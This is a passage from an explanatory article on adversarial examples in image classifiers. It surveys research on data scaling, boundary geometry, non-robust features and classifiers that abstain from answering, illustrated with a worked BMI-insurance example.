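Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000. The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench is 42.66%, also with 50 million generated images.

### Where more data helps little or does harm

More training data can widen the gap between how well an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one do on unaltered inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a problem much like the one with two bell curves. If the attacker's reach is larger than the features' averages, the adversarially trained classifier falls further behind with every additional example. If the reach is smaller, the gap grows at first but eventually shrinks to zero.

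If a feature has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, an attacker who can change it by 1.2 can more than cancel its average. A robust classifier should therefore ignore the feature, even though it is useful on unaltered inputs. With 4 training examples, the feature's sample average exceeds 1.2 by chance about 42% of the time, and adversarial training then uses the feature when it shouldn't. With 400 examples, this happens only about 2% of the time.

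With a reach of 0.9, the feature is worth using, but its advantage is so small that detecting it takes many examples. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the difference grows until there are at least 18 examples, or at least 36 with a reach of 0.99.

These examples don't show the protection itself getting worse, because Chen and colleagues compared losses on unaltered inputs only. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the best networks in the table trained with added images do better than the network trained without them, on both altered and unaltered photographs. The theorem is a warning for cases where the attacker can make changes that are large compared with the useful differences between classes.

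Some training examples reduce robust accuracy. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed 10,000 images and trained adversarially on the rest.

| Images removed | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.19% | 51.80% |
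| the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the data improved robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but only when those were the hardest examples. Lee and colleagues argue that this is because hard examples are close to the boundary and an attack makes them even harder, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. In one test, a network trained with the 5,000 hardest images resisted attacks on up to 100% of them, while a network trained without them resisted attacks on none. A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.68% on new photographs, below the 10% expected from guessing. Ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60% accuracy on unattacked photographs, almost as high as ordinary training on the 10,000 easiest.

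Removing images has limited benefit. Robust accuracy fell again once Lee and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the images, and every version lost ordinary accuracy. Their result supports choosing examples carefully, but the two-point loss from removing easy images shows that quantity still matters.

Zimmerli and colleagues studied far larger datasets, comparing 36 existing image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Most had no adversarial training. The attacks came in six groups: random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, inserted objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same subjects. None of the attacks used a gradient or had a limit on its size. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the classifier got wrong after the change.

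On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in network size. But larger networks usually get more data, so the first figure includes part of the effect of size. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by 0.46 points and a tenfold increase in size lowered it by 12.5 points. Over the whole range of training data, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first estimate gives a drop of about 13 points from more data, and the second gives about 2.

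The lowest success rate, 10.3%, was for DINOv2-G, a network trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two networks trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did no better. The 36 classifiers also differed in design and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data as well as an experiment with subsets could. Zimmerli and colleagues say that attacks using gradients still need testing. Schmidt and colleagues used only such attacks, so the two studies' findings on data aren't directly comparable.

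## Is too little data the real cause?

In the height-and-weight example, the shortage of training data causes about three quarters of the error, and the mistakes are borderline cases. Among people between 150 and 200 cm tall, everyone the classifier gets wrong is within 4.25 kg of the true boundary. If image classifiers failed the same way, attackers would be exploiting pictures that are hard to classify, and more examples of such pictures would fix the problem.

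But people can easily recognize what is in most altered images that fool a classifier. The altered photograph that a network classified as a miniature poodle still plainly shows a panda. The photograph is far from the true boundary but very close to the learned one.

### A feature that never varies

Suppose the insurer also records the temperature of the room with the scale, and it was exactly 20 °C for all six people in the training set. The classifier can now use a third feature:

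score = weight − height + 98 + k × (temperature − 20)

As before, the classifier flags anyone whose score is above zero. The last term is zero for all six people, so every value of k fits them equally well. The correct value is 0, because temperature has no effect on BMI, and the widest-margin rule would choose 0. A program that starts with a random k and adjusts it to reduce errors would keep the random value, because k doesn't affect the errors on these six people.

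Suppose k is 100. The person in the training set who is 170 cm tall and weighs 88 kg has a BMI of 30.4 and a score of 16. If the room is 0.17 °C cooler, the score drops to −1 and the classifier no longer labels them overweight. They are far from the true boundary, since they would have to lose almost 16 kg to stop being overweight. A test on a million new customers would miss the problem if the room was always at 20 °C, and training on those customers wouldn't fix it.

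A learned boundary can therefore be accurate where there are data but badly wrong very close to them, in a direction in which the data never vary. A drawing of two features can't show this if the data vary in both. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel call the usual two-dimensional drawing of adversarial examples "highly misleading".

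Photographs barely vary in many directions of pixel space, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and most combinations of pixel values look like noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to a chosen class, such as cats. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10.

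The starting noise already varied in every dimension, so some of this spread comes from the method. But if the network classified cats as people do, the method would have had to remove nearly all of that spread. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the accepted images varied in fewer dimensions. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a network's "cat" region extends far beyond the images a person would call cats.

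### A boundary that tilts to fit a few odd examples

The temperature example doesn't explain why k would be as large as 100. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) propose that this happens because the training procedure fits a few troublesome examples by using directions in which the data hardly vary.

Suppose a seventh person joins the training set, also 170 cm tall and 88 kg, and a clerk mistakenly records them as not overweight. The room was at 19.8 °C that day. Two people now have the same height and weight but different labels, so only the temperature can separate them. If the rest of the rule is unchanged, a procedure that must fit every label needs a k above 80. The answers for the other six stay the same, but a slight draught can now change the temperature enough to reverse them.

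*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, an article on Tanay's website, shows this with a two-dimensional toy problem. The images in two classes differ along one axis and don't vary along the other, so a steeply tilted line separates them as well as an upright one. When a single noisy point lies off the axis, ordinary training tilts the line to get it right. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large coefficients to the training loss:

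total loss = average loss on the training examples + λ‖w‖²

Here w is the list of coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is large enough, fitting the noisy point would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the training loss, so the line stays upright.

The article also derives a formula for how much a tilt weakens a flat boundary. If both classes have equally many examples, then

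average distance to the boundary = ½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the boundary and one at right angles to the line joining the class averages. Misclassified examples count as negative distances. For the six people, the class averages are 23.3 kg apart at the same height. A boundary with no tilt has an average distance of 11.7 but misclassifies the person at (160, 72). The insurer's line, tilted by 45°, gets everyone right at an average distance of 8.2. With k = 100 the tilt is 89.4° and the average distance is 0.12, with no gain in accuracy.

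Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half. An attacker could cross its boundary only by turning the right half grey, which makes the image a borderline case for people too. So having 10,000 features does not by itself make a classifier fragile.

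Next, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. A version of the classifier that could ignore some training examples tilted by only 3° and remained hard to fool. A version that had to fit them all tilted by 87° and could be fooled by changes that people could barely see. On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in steps increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so the most fragile boundaries were not the most accurate.

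More data would reduce this kind of tilting. With a million of these images, 50,000 would be noise with arbitrary labels, and no flat boundary in 10,000 dimensions could fit them all. Better regularisation would also reduce it, using only the original images.

This account is weakest for deep networks, where Tanay and Griffin offer it only as a hypothesis. Even for flat boundaries, the penalty worked only when the classifier used the pixel values directly. After a standard preprocessing step that gives all directions the same variance, the regularised classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. The later article reports that a strong penalty made a small digit-reading network harder to fool and reduced its test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, but that the penalty seems to help less as networks become deeper.

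### Thin surfaces in a large space

Many small coefficients can do as much damage as one large one. Suppose that the insurer records m features that never vary, and that each has a coefficient of 1 or −1 left over from a random start. For the person of 170 cm and 88 kg,

distance to the boundary = 16 / √(2 + m)

The distance is 11.3 with no such features, 1.6 with 100, and 0.29 with 3,000, although none of the coefficients is unusual.

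In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) treat the data of each class as a thin surface in a higher-dimensional space. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the surface. To be robust, a classifier must be correct on the surface and everywhere an attacker can reach from it, and the attacker can move in every direction.

In one experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two classes that were concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. They placed 1,000 training points on each circle, enough to leave no large gaps, and then added dimensions in which the circles didn't vary. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose, even though the training points covered the circles just as densely. With a codimension of 500, 93% of the attacks pointed within 10° of a direction perpendicular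 to the circle.

Adversarial training did not solve the problem in a second experiment. The classes were two parallel squares at a distance of 2, and every point of a square was within 1 of one of the 450 training points. Adversarial training is meant to make the network classify correctly everything in a ball of radius 1 around each training point. These balls cover the squares, but in a space of d dimensions they fill at most about π/d of the region within 1 of the squares, which is 3% for 100 dimensions and 0.6% for 500. Attacks on these networks still succeeded with changes smaller than 1. Using 1,682 or 6,498 training points made the networks more robust, especially when the space had few dimensions beyond the squares' two.

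A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, classified every attacked input correctly with only 450 training points. This is because moving an input away from a flat surface at a right angle adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point on that surface. For two parallel squares, moving in any extra dimension except the one that separates them therefore doesn't change which training point is nearest.

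This success is also the best objection to blaming codimension alone. Both methods had the same training points and unused directions, but only the networks were fragile. Codimension makes boundary errors possible, but the training method determines whether they occur.

Attacks can also stay on the surface where natural data lie. Shamir and colleagues cite 2019 work by Stutz and others that treats such cases as ordinary generalisation errors. A mismatch between the learned and true boundaries describes these errors well, and more training examples should reduce them.

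### A boundary that hugs the data

Shamir and colleagues argue that training pulls a network's boundary towards the data. They imagine the images as a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters on it. When they trained a network on such data, it produced a nearly horizontal boundary close to the sheet, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. Shallow dimples in the boundary took it below the red clusters and above the blue ones.

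The insurer's rule with k = 100 has this shape. At each height and weight, its boundary is at 20 − (weight − height + 98)/100 °C. For the two people who are 170 cm tall, that is 19.84 °C for the one who weighs 88 kg and 20.14 °C for the one who weighs 58 kg. The boundary is an almost level sheet just below the overweight people and just above the others.

According to Shamir and colleagues, training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly towards the sheet of real images, because most corrections push it that way, and then slowly forms dimples that put each example on the correct side. The dimples are easier to form if the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, because they can then be very shallow. This steepness also means that a tiny step off the sheet changes the network's answer. People see such a step as noise because it doesn't lead towards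 real images of the other class.

They observed both phases in networks with two or three input features. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell quickly during the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. But it was already small before training, so the CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than the low-dimensional results.

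They also split attacks on real images into a part along the estimated image surface and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part was almost enough to fool the network, while the part along the surface had little effect. When they forced attacks to stay on the surface, the changes had to be much larger and became meaningful to people, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it resemble a bird. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that links images with text, where attacks shift the model's internal representation of an image towards directions that ordinary images rarely use.

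The surface in these tests is estimated by a network that compresses and reconstructs images, so the split is only approximate. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why an attack on one network often fools another. Two boundaries could lie close to the same data and still have their dimples on opposite sides at a new image.

### When the best possible classifier is known

Nobody knows whether a classifier for real photographs could be both accurate and robust, and the proofs based on concentration of measure don't settle the question. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this uncertainty by creating image datasets for which they could calculate the best possible classifier.

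They started with photographs of faces and handwritten digits. For each class, they fitted a probability model made of many thin, flat patches, each with a little noise around it, and generated new images from the model. The faces were slightly blurred but realistic. Since they knew the probability of every image under both models, they could also write down the most accurate rule for two equally common classes:

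answer "class 1" if p₁(x) > p₂(x), and "class 2" otherwise

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of image x under the two models.

Whether this rule resists attack depends on the noise. Suppose both classes average 0 in some direction, but class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class 2 of 0.5. If nothing else distinguishes the classes, any value further than 0.028 from zero is more likely to come from class 2. A tiny step in that direction can therefore change the best classifier's output, however much data there is. Richardson and Weiss proved that such asymmetry can put almost every image of a class next to the optimal boundary.

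If the noise is small and equal in both classes, the optimal boundary is halfway between their surfaces. For male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the other class's surface was 6.2, and fooling the optimal classifier took an average change of 3.3. When Richardson and Weiss added a noisy patch to each class to create an asymmetry, the average change needed fell to 0.9. Changes to a face below about 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 were plain to see.

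They then trained ordinary classifiers on 15 symmetric datasets, 12 of faces and 3 of digits. One was a convolutional network, a common design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Another was a kernel support vector machine. It compares a new image x with each training image x′ by a similarity that falls with distance,

similarity = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

and adds up these similarities with weights chosen to give a wide margin. The setting γ controls how fast similarity fades. The table shows the average change needed to fool each classifier on five of the datasets, and the last column gives the kernel machine's accuracy without an attack. The other classifiers were all 100% accurate on these five.

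| Task | Best possible classifier | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine | Kernel support vector machine | Kernel machine's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 | 96% |
| Glasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 | 100% |
| Heavy make-up or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 | 96% |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 | 100% |
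| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 | 100% |

The convolutional networks were vulnerable on all 15 datasets, most clearly on the faces. Increasing the number of training images to one million did not make them significantly less vulnerable, and neither did making the networks wider or deeper. The program generated these images during training, so memorising a few odd examples is unlikely to explain the vulnerability.

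This experiment is the strongest evidence that lack of data doesn't fully explain the errors. The kernel machine learned a much more robust boundary from the same images, so they contained enough information for one. The result is consistent with the theorems that robust learning can require more examples, which show that every method fails when there are too few. It shows that a standard method can also fail when there are enough.

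The comparison has limits. The kernel machine was less accurate on several face datasets, with a low of 86% for brown hair. Its robustness may also be somewhat overstated. The attack failed on 4% to 26% of the images even though it could make changes of any size, and the averages count only the successes. Even when the attack succeeded, it may not have found the smallest change that would work. However, Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the tests with a stronger attack and got similar results.

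A wide margin isn't sufficient either. The linear machine is also trained to have one, but it was the easiest to fool because its flat boundary has the wrong shape for these classes. Adversarial training made the convolutional network robust at only one of the settings tried, where its accuracy fell well below the kernel machine's.

The ranking was the same on real photographs, where the best classifier is unknown. It took larger changes to fool the kernel machine than the network on five face tasks and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but the kernel machine was about 7% less accurate on average on the CIFAR-10 pairs. Richardson and Weiss hope that better regularisation could make convolutional networks as robust, and they don't recommend going back to kernel machines.

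### Patterns that people ignore

The unused directions discussed so far contain no information about the label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of the directions attackers use do contain information about the label, and that networks are right to use it if accuracy is the only goal. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues describe this theory and repeat its main experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

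Suppose the insurer weighs most overweight customers in the afternoon, when the room is at 20.1 °C, and most others in the morning, when it is at 19.9 °C. Temperature now helps predict the label for new customers as well as those in the training set. But anyone who can cool the thermometer by 0.2 °C can make temperature predict the wrong label for most overweight customers. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a non-robust feature. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature φ is useful if the average of y × φ(x) is clearly above zero. It is non-robust if the average doesn't stay above zero when an attacker changes each input within the allowed limits.

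The main experiment looks for such patterns in photographs:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and alter the image slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class, so that a picture of a dog, for example, has the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

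The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. But when Crawford and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 62.0% of the test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a harder version, they replaced every class with the next one on the list, so a network that relied on what the pictures visibly show would have been wrong every time. The network trained on this version still classified 33.4% correctly. The faint changes must have contained information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

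Shamir and colleagues explain this result geometrically. If the first network's boundary passes just below a cat picture, the attack moves the picture to the same distance below the boundary and labels it "guacamole". The second network then has to put its boundary just above the altered picture, about where the first one was, so the original picture is again on the "cat" side. They consider this explanation compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

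In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran published a counterexample, a way to build attacks that fool one network but not others with the same design and training data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the work, networks trained on the altered images and their wrong labels scored only 11.3% when those labels were random and 7.8% when they were shifted. The images therefore contained little or nothing that helps with ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one trained network.

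To distinguish attacks that use a pattern in the data from those that exploit a bug, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the attack probably uses a pattern in the data. If their answers hardly change, it exploits a bug. The score is the change in the copies' average output, divided by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score of 1 means the output changed as much as it typically differs between the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1.

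| Largest change to each colour value (out of 255) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful attacks, but larger attacks mostly use patterns that all the copies have learned. Bugs still exist at larger sizes, and a deliberate search with Nakkiran's method can find them, but the attack follows the gradient, which tends to lead to shared patterns. The score also depends on the assumption that copies of a network learn the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues expect many attacks to combine bugs and shared patterns.

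The distinction helps explain why attacks transfer between models, which the dimpled-manifold account does not. Networks that rely on the same fragile pattern make the same mistake when an attacker reverses it. The two kinds of error also respond to different remedies. Training that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its coefficients reduced the share of bugs at the smallest attack size from 64.3% to 27.8%. It didn't increase the change needed to reverse a shared pattern, but adversarial training made that change about four times as large.

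A second objection concerns robust features, the patterns that survive an attack. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only these, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way was partly robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network's accuracy was 42.2% when an attacker could change each colour value by 3, but only 2.0% for changes of 8. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6% on the same tests. Crawford and colleagues found that their network was using fragile patterns again, probably because robust patterns are partly made up of them, whereas other researchers took such gaps as a sign that robust features are not enough. Crawford and colleagues' finding means that changing the dataset doesn't control what a network learns from it.

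### Which explanations are compatible

The accounts disagree less than their authors' criticisms of one another suggest, because many of them describe different parts of the same process.

| Account | Main cause | Would more ordinary examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Two boundaries with gaps between examples | Amount of data | Yes, if the classifier can draw the right shape |
| Boundary tilting | Training method, which fits odd examples through unused directions | Partly, but so would regularisation |
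| Codimension | Geometry of the data | Little, because the examples stay on the surface |
| Dimpled manifold | Geometry and training method | Little, for the same reason |
| Bayes-optimal comparison | Training method, or geometry if the classes are asymmetric | Not for the networks tested, with up to a million images |
| Predictive but fragile features | Patterns in the data and a training method that rewards using them | No, because the patterns also hold in new examples |

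The three geometric accounts are easy to combine. Codimension describes the directions in which the data doesn't vary, and tilting and dimpling are two ways a trained boundary can go wrong in those directions. Shamir and colleagues say their dimpled boundary looks tilted if one zooms in on two neighbouring examples. They also associate fragile features with directions off the image surface. The two can't match exactly, because a feature has to vary at least slightly across real images to predict anything.

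The theories also conflict over what adversarial training does. Under the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, it makes a network rely on different patterns, whereas Shamir and colleagues think it mostly deepens the dimples in the same boundary. Richardson and Weiss object that convolutional networks learned fragile boundaries even from their symmetric data, which lacked the asymmetries that make fragile features useful. Fragile features can therefore be one cause but not the only one, as the adversarial bugs also suggest.

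Lack of data is still part of the explanation for real images. Additional photographs made CIFAR-10 networks more robust, but those networks also had adversarial training, which adds examples in directions where there are no photographs. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, a network trained without it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images classified 94.1% of unaltered photographs correctly but had a robust accuracy of only 0.7%.

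## Can a classifier tell which inputs are in doubt?

The insurer can't avoid mistakes by refusing to classify people in the error region, because it would need to know the true boundary to identify that region, and if it knew the true boundary, it wouldn't need a classifier. But it can use the training set alone to work out the region of disagreement, where rules that fit all the examples can still classify people differently.

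### What six people leave open

A straight line that fits the six people has to cross the 160 cm mark between 52 and 72 kg and the 180 cm mark between 72 and 92 kg. At 170 cm it is then somewhere from 62 to 82 kg, so it also separates the two people of that height, who weigh 58 and 88 kg. If the line is at u kg for 160 cm and at v kg for 180 cm, its threshold at height h is

threshold = u + (v − u) × (h − 160) / 20

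At 200 cm this equals 2v − u, which ranges from 2 × 72 − 72 = 72 kg to 2 × 92 − 52 = 132 kg.

| Height (cm) | Lowest threshold (kg) | Highest threshold (kg) | Width (kg) | True threshold (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 32 | 72 | 40 | 56.25 |
| 160 | 52 | 72 | 20 | 64 |
| 170 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 72.25 |
| 180 | 72 | 92 | 20 | 81 |
| 190 | 72 | 112 | 40 | 90.25 |
| 200 | 72 | 132 | 60 | 100 |

Between 160 and 180 cm, the disputed strip covers 20 × 20 = 400 square units. Within the weight range of 40 to 120 kg, it covers another 284 units from 150 to 160 cm and 764 from 180 to 200 cm. The total is 1,448 of the rectangle's 4,000 units, or 36%.

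The error region lies entirely inside this strip but covers only 80 units, or 2.0% of the rectangle. A classifier that gave no answer in the strip would make no mistakes in the rectangle, but it would withhold about 17 correct answers for every wrong one.

### Answering only when every line agrees

A selective classifier may refuse to answer, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses the strictest kind, which answers only if all the rules in its family that fit the training data agree. If the true rule belongs to the family, it is one of those rules, so a unanimous answer is always correct. The paper also proves that no other method guaranteed to make no mistakes can have higher coverage.

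For flat boundaries, the classifier can detect doubt with two checks instead of comparing infinitely many lines. It adds the new person to the training set as "overweight" and checks whether a straight line can still separate the two groups, then does the same with "not overweight". If a line can separate them in both cases, the classifier gives no answer. For a person of 170 cm and 60 kg, the "overweight" check fails, because any line above the people at (160, 52) and (180, 72) is also above the point halfway between them, (170, 62), and so above the new person. The classifier therefore answers "not overweight". The man of 185 cm who slimmed to 86.9 kg passes both checks, so he gets no answer and his trick fails.

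In the one-feature weight task, the inputs in doubt lie between the heaviest person labelled not overweight and the lightest person labelled overweight. With n people in the training set, this range is 160/n kg wide on average, four times the average boundary error of 40/n kg. A classifier that refuses to label inputs in this range would refuse 10% of inputs to avoid an error rate of 2.5% when trained on 20 people, and 1% to avoid an error rate of 0.25% when trained on 200.

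Coverage doesn't always improve with more training data. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a case in which all inputs lie on two arcs, one for each class, that bulge towards each other. Every new point on an arc lies outside the polygon formed by the training points on that arc, so some line can still separate it from those points. The classifier therefore refuses every new input, however many examples it has seen. But when the data come from a mixture of bell curves with a fixed number of features, coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.

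The strict method refuses more inputs when there are more features. A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate d + 1 points in general position however they are labelled, so the method refuses practically everything until the training set has more examples than features. For small colour images, that means more than 3,072 examples. A feature that never varies in training also causes refusals. If the insurer records the room temperature, and it was always 20 °C in the training set, the method refuses any customer weighed at 20.01 °C, whatever their height and weight. This stops an attacker who changes the room temperature, but it also refuses every honest customer weighed when the room is slightly warmer or cooler than 20 °C.

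### When the true boundary is outside the family

The guarantee of no mistakes doesn't apply to the insurer, because the BMI curve is not a straight line. With six people, this causes no mistakes in the rectangle because the strip is wide enough to contain the curve. Adding two more people makes the strip too narrow to contain it.

Suppose the insurer adds a person of 150 cm and 56 kg and a person of 200 cm and 99.5 kg, both correctly labelled "not overweight". Every line that fits all eight people passes above both new points, so at 175 cm it is above 77.75 kg. Every such line therefore classifies a person of 175 cm and 77 kg as not overweight, which is wrong because that person has a BMI of 25.1. The extra data narrowed the region where the lines give different answers, which left part of the error region outside it.

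With enough people near the curve, no straight line fits them all, so the strict method has no lines to compare. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) set the more modest goal of matching the best rule in the family whenever the classifier answers. They proved that this is possible under certain conditions, but the exact method is computationally hard, so they used an approximation. If the insurer's classifier matched the best straight line, it would still repeat that line's mistakes.

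### A guarantee against any input at all

Most guarantees against attack hold only if the attacker moves an input no further than a set limit. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes that limit by letting the classifier abstain (refuse to answer) and by showing it a batch of test inputs before it decides which to answer.

The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h as well as the correct rule, the training data and the algorithm, takes a batch of n new inputs and replaces any number of them with inputs of their choice. The learner then sees the altered batch without labels and chooses which inputs to refuse to classify.

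The batch is necessary because an attacker who has found one mistake can submit it a thousand times. A classifier that judges each input separately makes the same mistake each time, but a batch shows that the inputs are piling up in one place. The algorithm, called Rejectron, uses this as follows:

1. Look for another rule in the family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
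2. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

Suppose the man's friends all follow his advice, so that a tenth of the insurer's batch is people who are 185 cm tall and weigh 86.9 kg. The insurer's line doesn't flag them, but the line weight = 0.875 × height − 75.8, which also fits the six training examples, does. With ε at 5%, Rejectron therefore can't stop while it still gives answers for them.

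The proof has two parts. The true rule is itself a candidate in step 1, because it agrees with h on the training set. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the inputs it still answered, the true rule would disagree with it on all of them and the algorithm would continue. Honest inputs are mostly safe because Rejectron never refuses a training example, and honest inputs come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong answers and the refusals of honest inputs each make up at most a share ε of the batch, where

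ε = √((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines on a plane and 3,073 for flat boundaries with 3,072 features. With δ at 1%, ε for the straight lines is 9.3% with 10,000 examples and 1.1% with a million. For the boundaries with 3,072 features, ε is still 36% with a million examples.

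Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the √(d/n) rate is the best possible in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning has a rate of d/n, so abstaining safely against arbitrary inputs takes far more data. There also can't be a fixed limit on how many altered inputs the classifier refuses, because an attacker could replace the whole batch with inputs unlike anything in the training set, and refusing them all may then be the right response.

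The true rule must again belong to the family. If the best rule in the family is wrong about a share η of both the training and the test inputs, no method can guarantee error and refusal rates below about √η. The attacker chooses the test inputs, so they can make η large. For example, if the batch contains equal numbers of people at (150, 56), (175, 77) and (200, 99.5), every straight line that fits the six people is wrong about at least a third of the batch.

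### What later work added

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best rule in the family for any set of labels, which can take an impractical amount of computing. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that abstaining safely is exactly as hard as learning with noise in only one of the two labels. Even that kind of learning is difficult for the earlier rules that answer "yes" only if every switch in a set is on. A fast method for these rules would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, according to *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026).

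*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that refusing a whole batch of inputs at once is equivalent to picking out individual inputs to refuse if the training data can have any distribution. Fast methods exist for some known distributions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first such methods for flat boundaries, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended them to rules that combine a fixed number of flat boundaries.

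Other work removes the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, the attacker inserts as many as they like, and the learner finds out the correct label after each. Every mistake counts, but a refusal counts only if the input was honest. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner who knows the distribution of honest inputs can keep within these limits over T rounds:

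mistakes ≤ d × log(1 + T) / log(4/3), and honest inputs refused ≤ 2 on average

For straight lines and a million inputs, that is at most 144 mistakes.

Guarantees are much weaker when the distribution is unknown. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first general method for this case, which works if the attacker chooses the inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible tradeoff, which keeps both mistakes and refusals to about √(dT), up to a constant factor, or roughly 1,700 each in the same example. For an attacker who reacts to earlier answers, their bound for flat boundaries includes the fifth power of the number of features. With 3,072 features this is about 10¹⁷, which makes the bound too large to be useful for images.

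### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

A neural network gives each class a score and usually converts the scores f₁, f₂, … into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

The simplest way for a classifier to abstain is to refuse any input for which its highest confidence is low. This can catch mistakes close to the learned boundary, where the scores are nearly equal, but not mistakes far from it. For example, the insurer's score, weight − height + 98, is 6 for the adult of 130 cm and 38 kg. If we treat this score as the difference between two class scores, the classifier is 99.8% confident in its wrong answer that this person is overweight.

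*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, approach 100% confidence as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. These networks divide the input space into finitely many pieces, and on each piece every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between the two highest scores generally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, 4 gives 98%, and 8 gives 99.97%.

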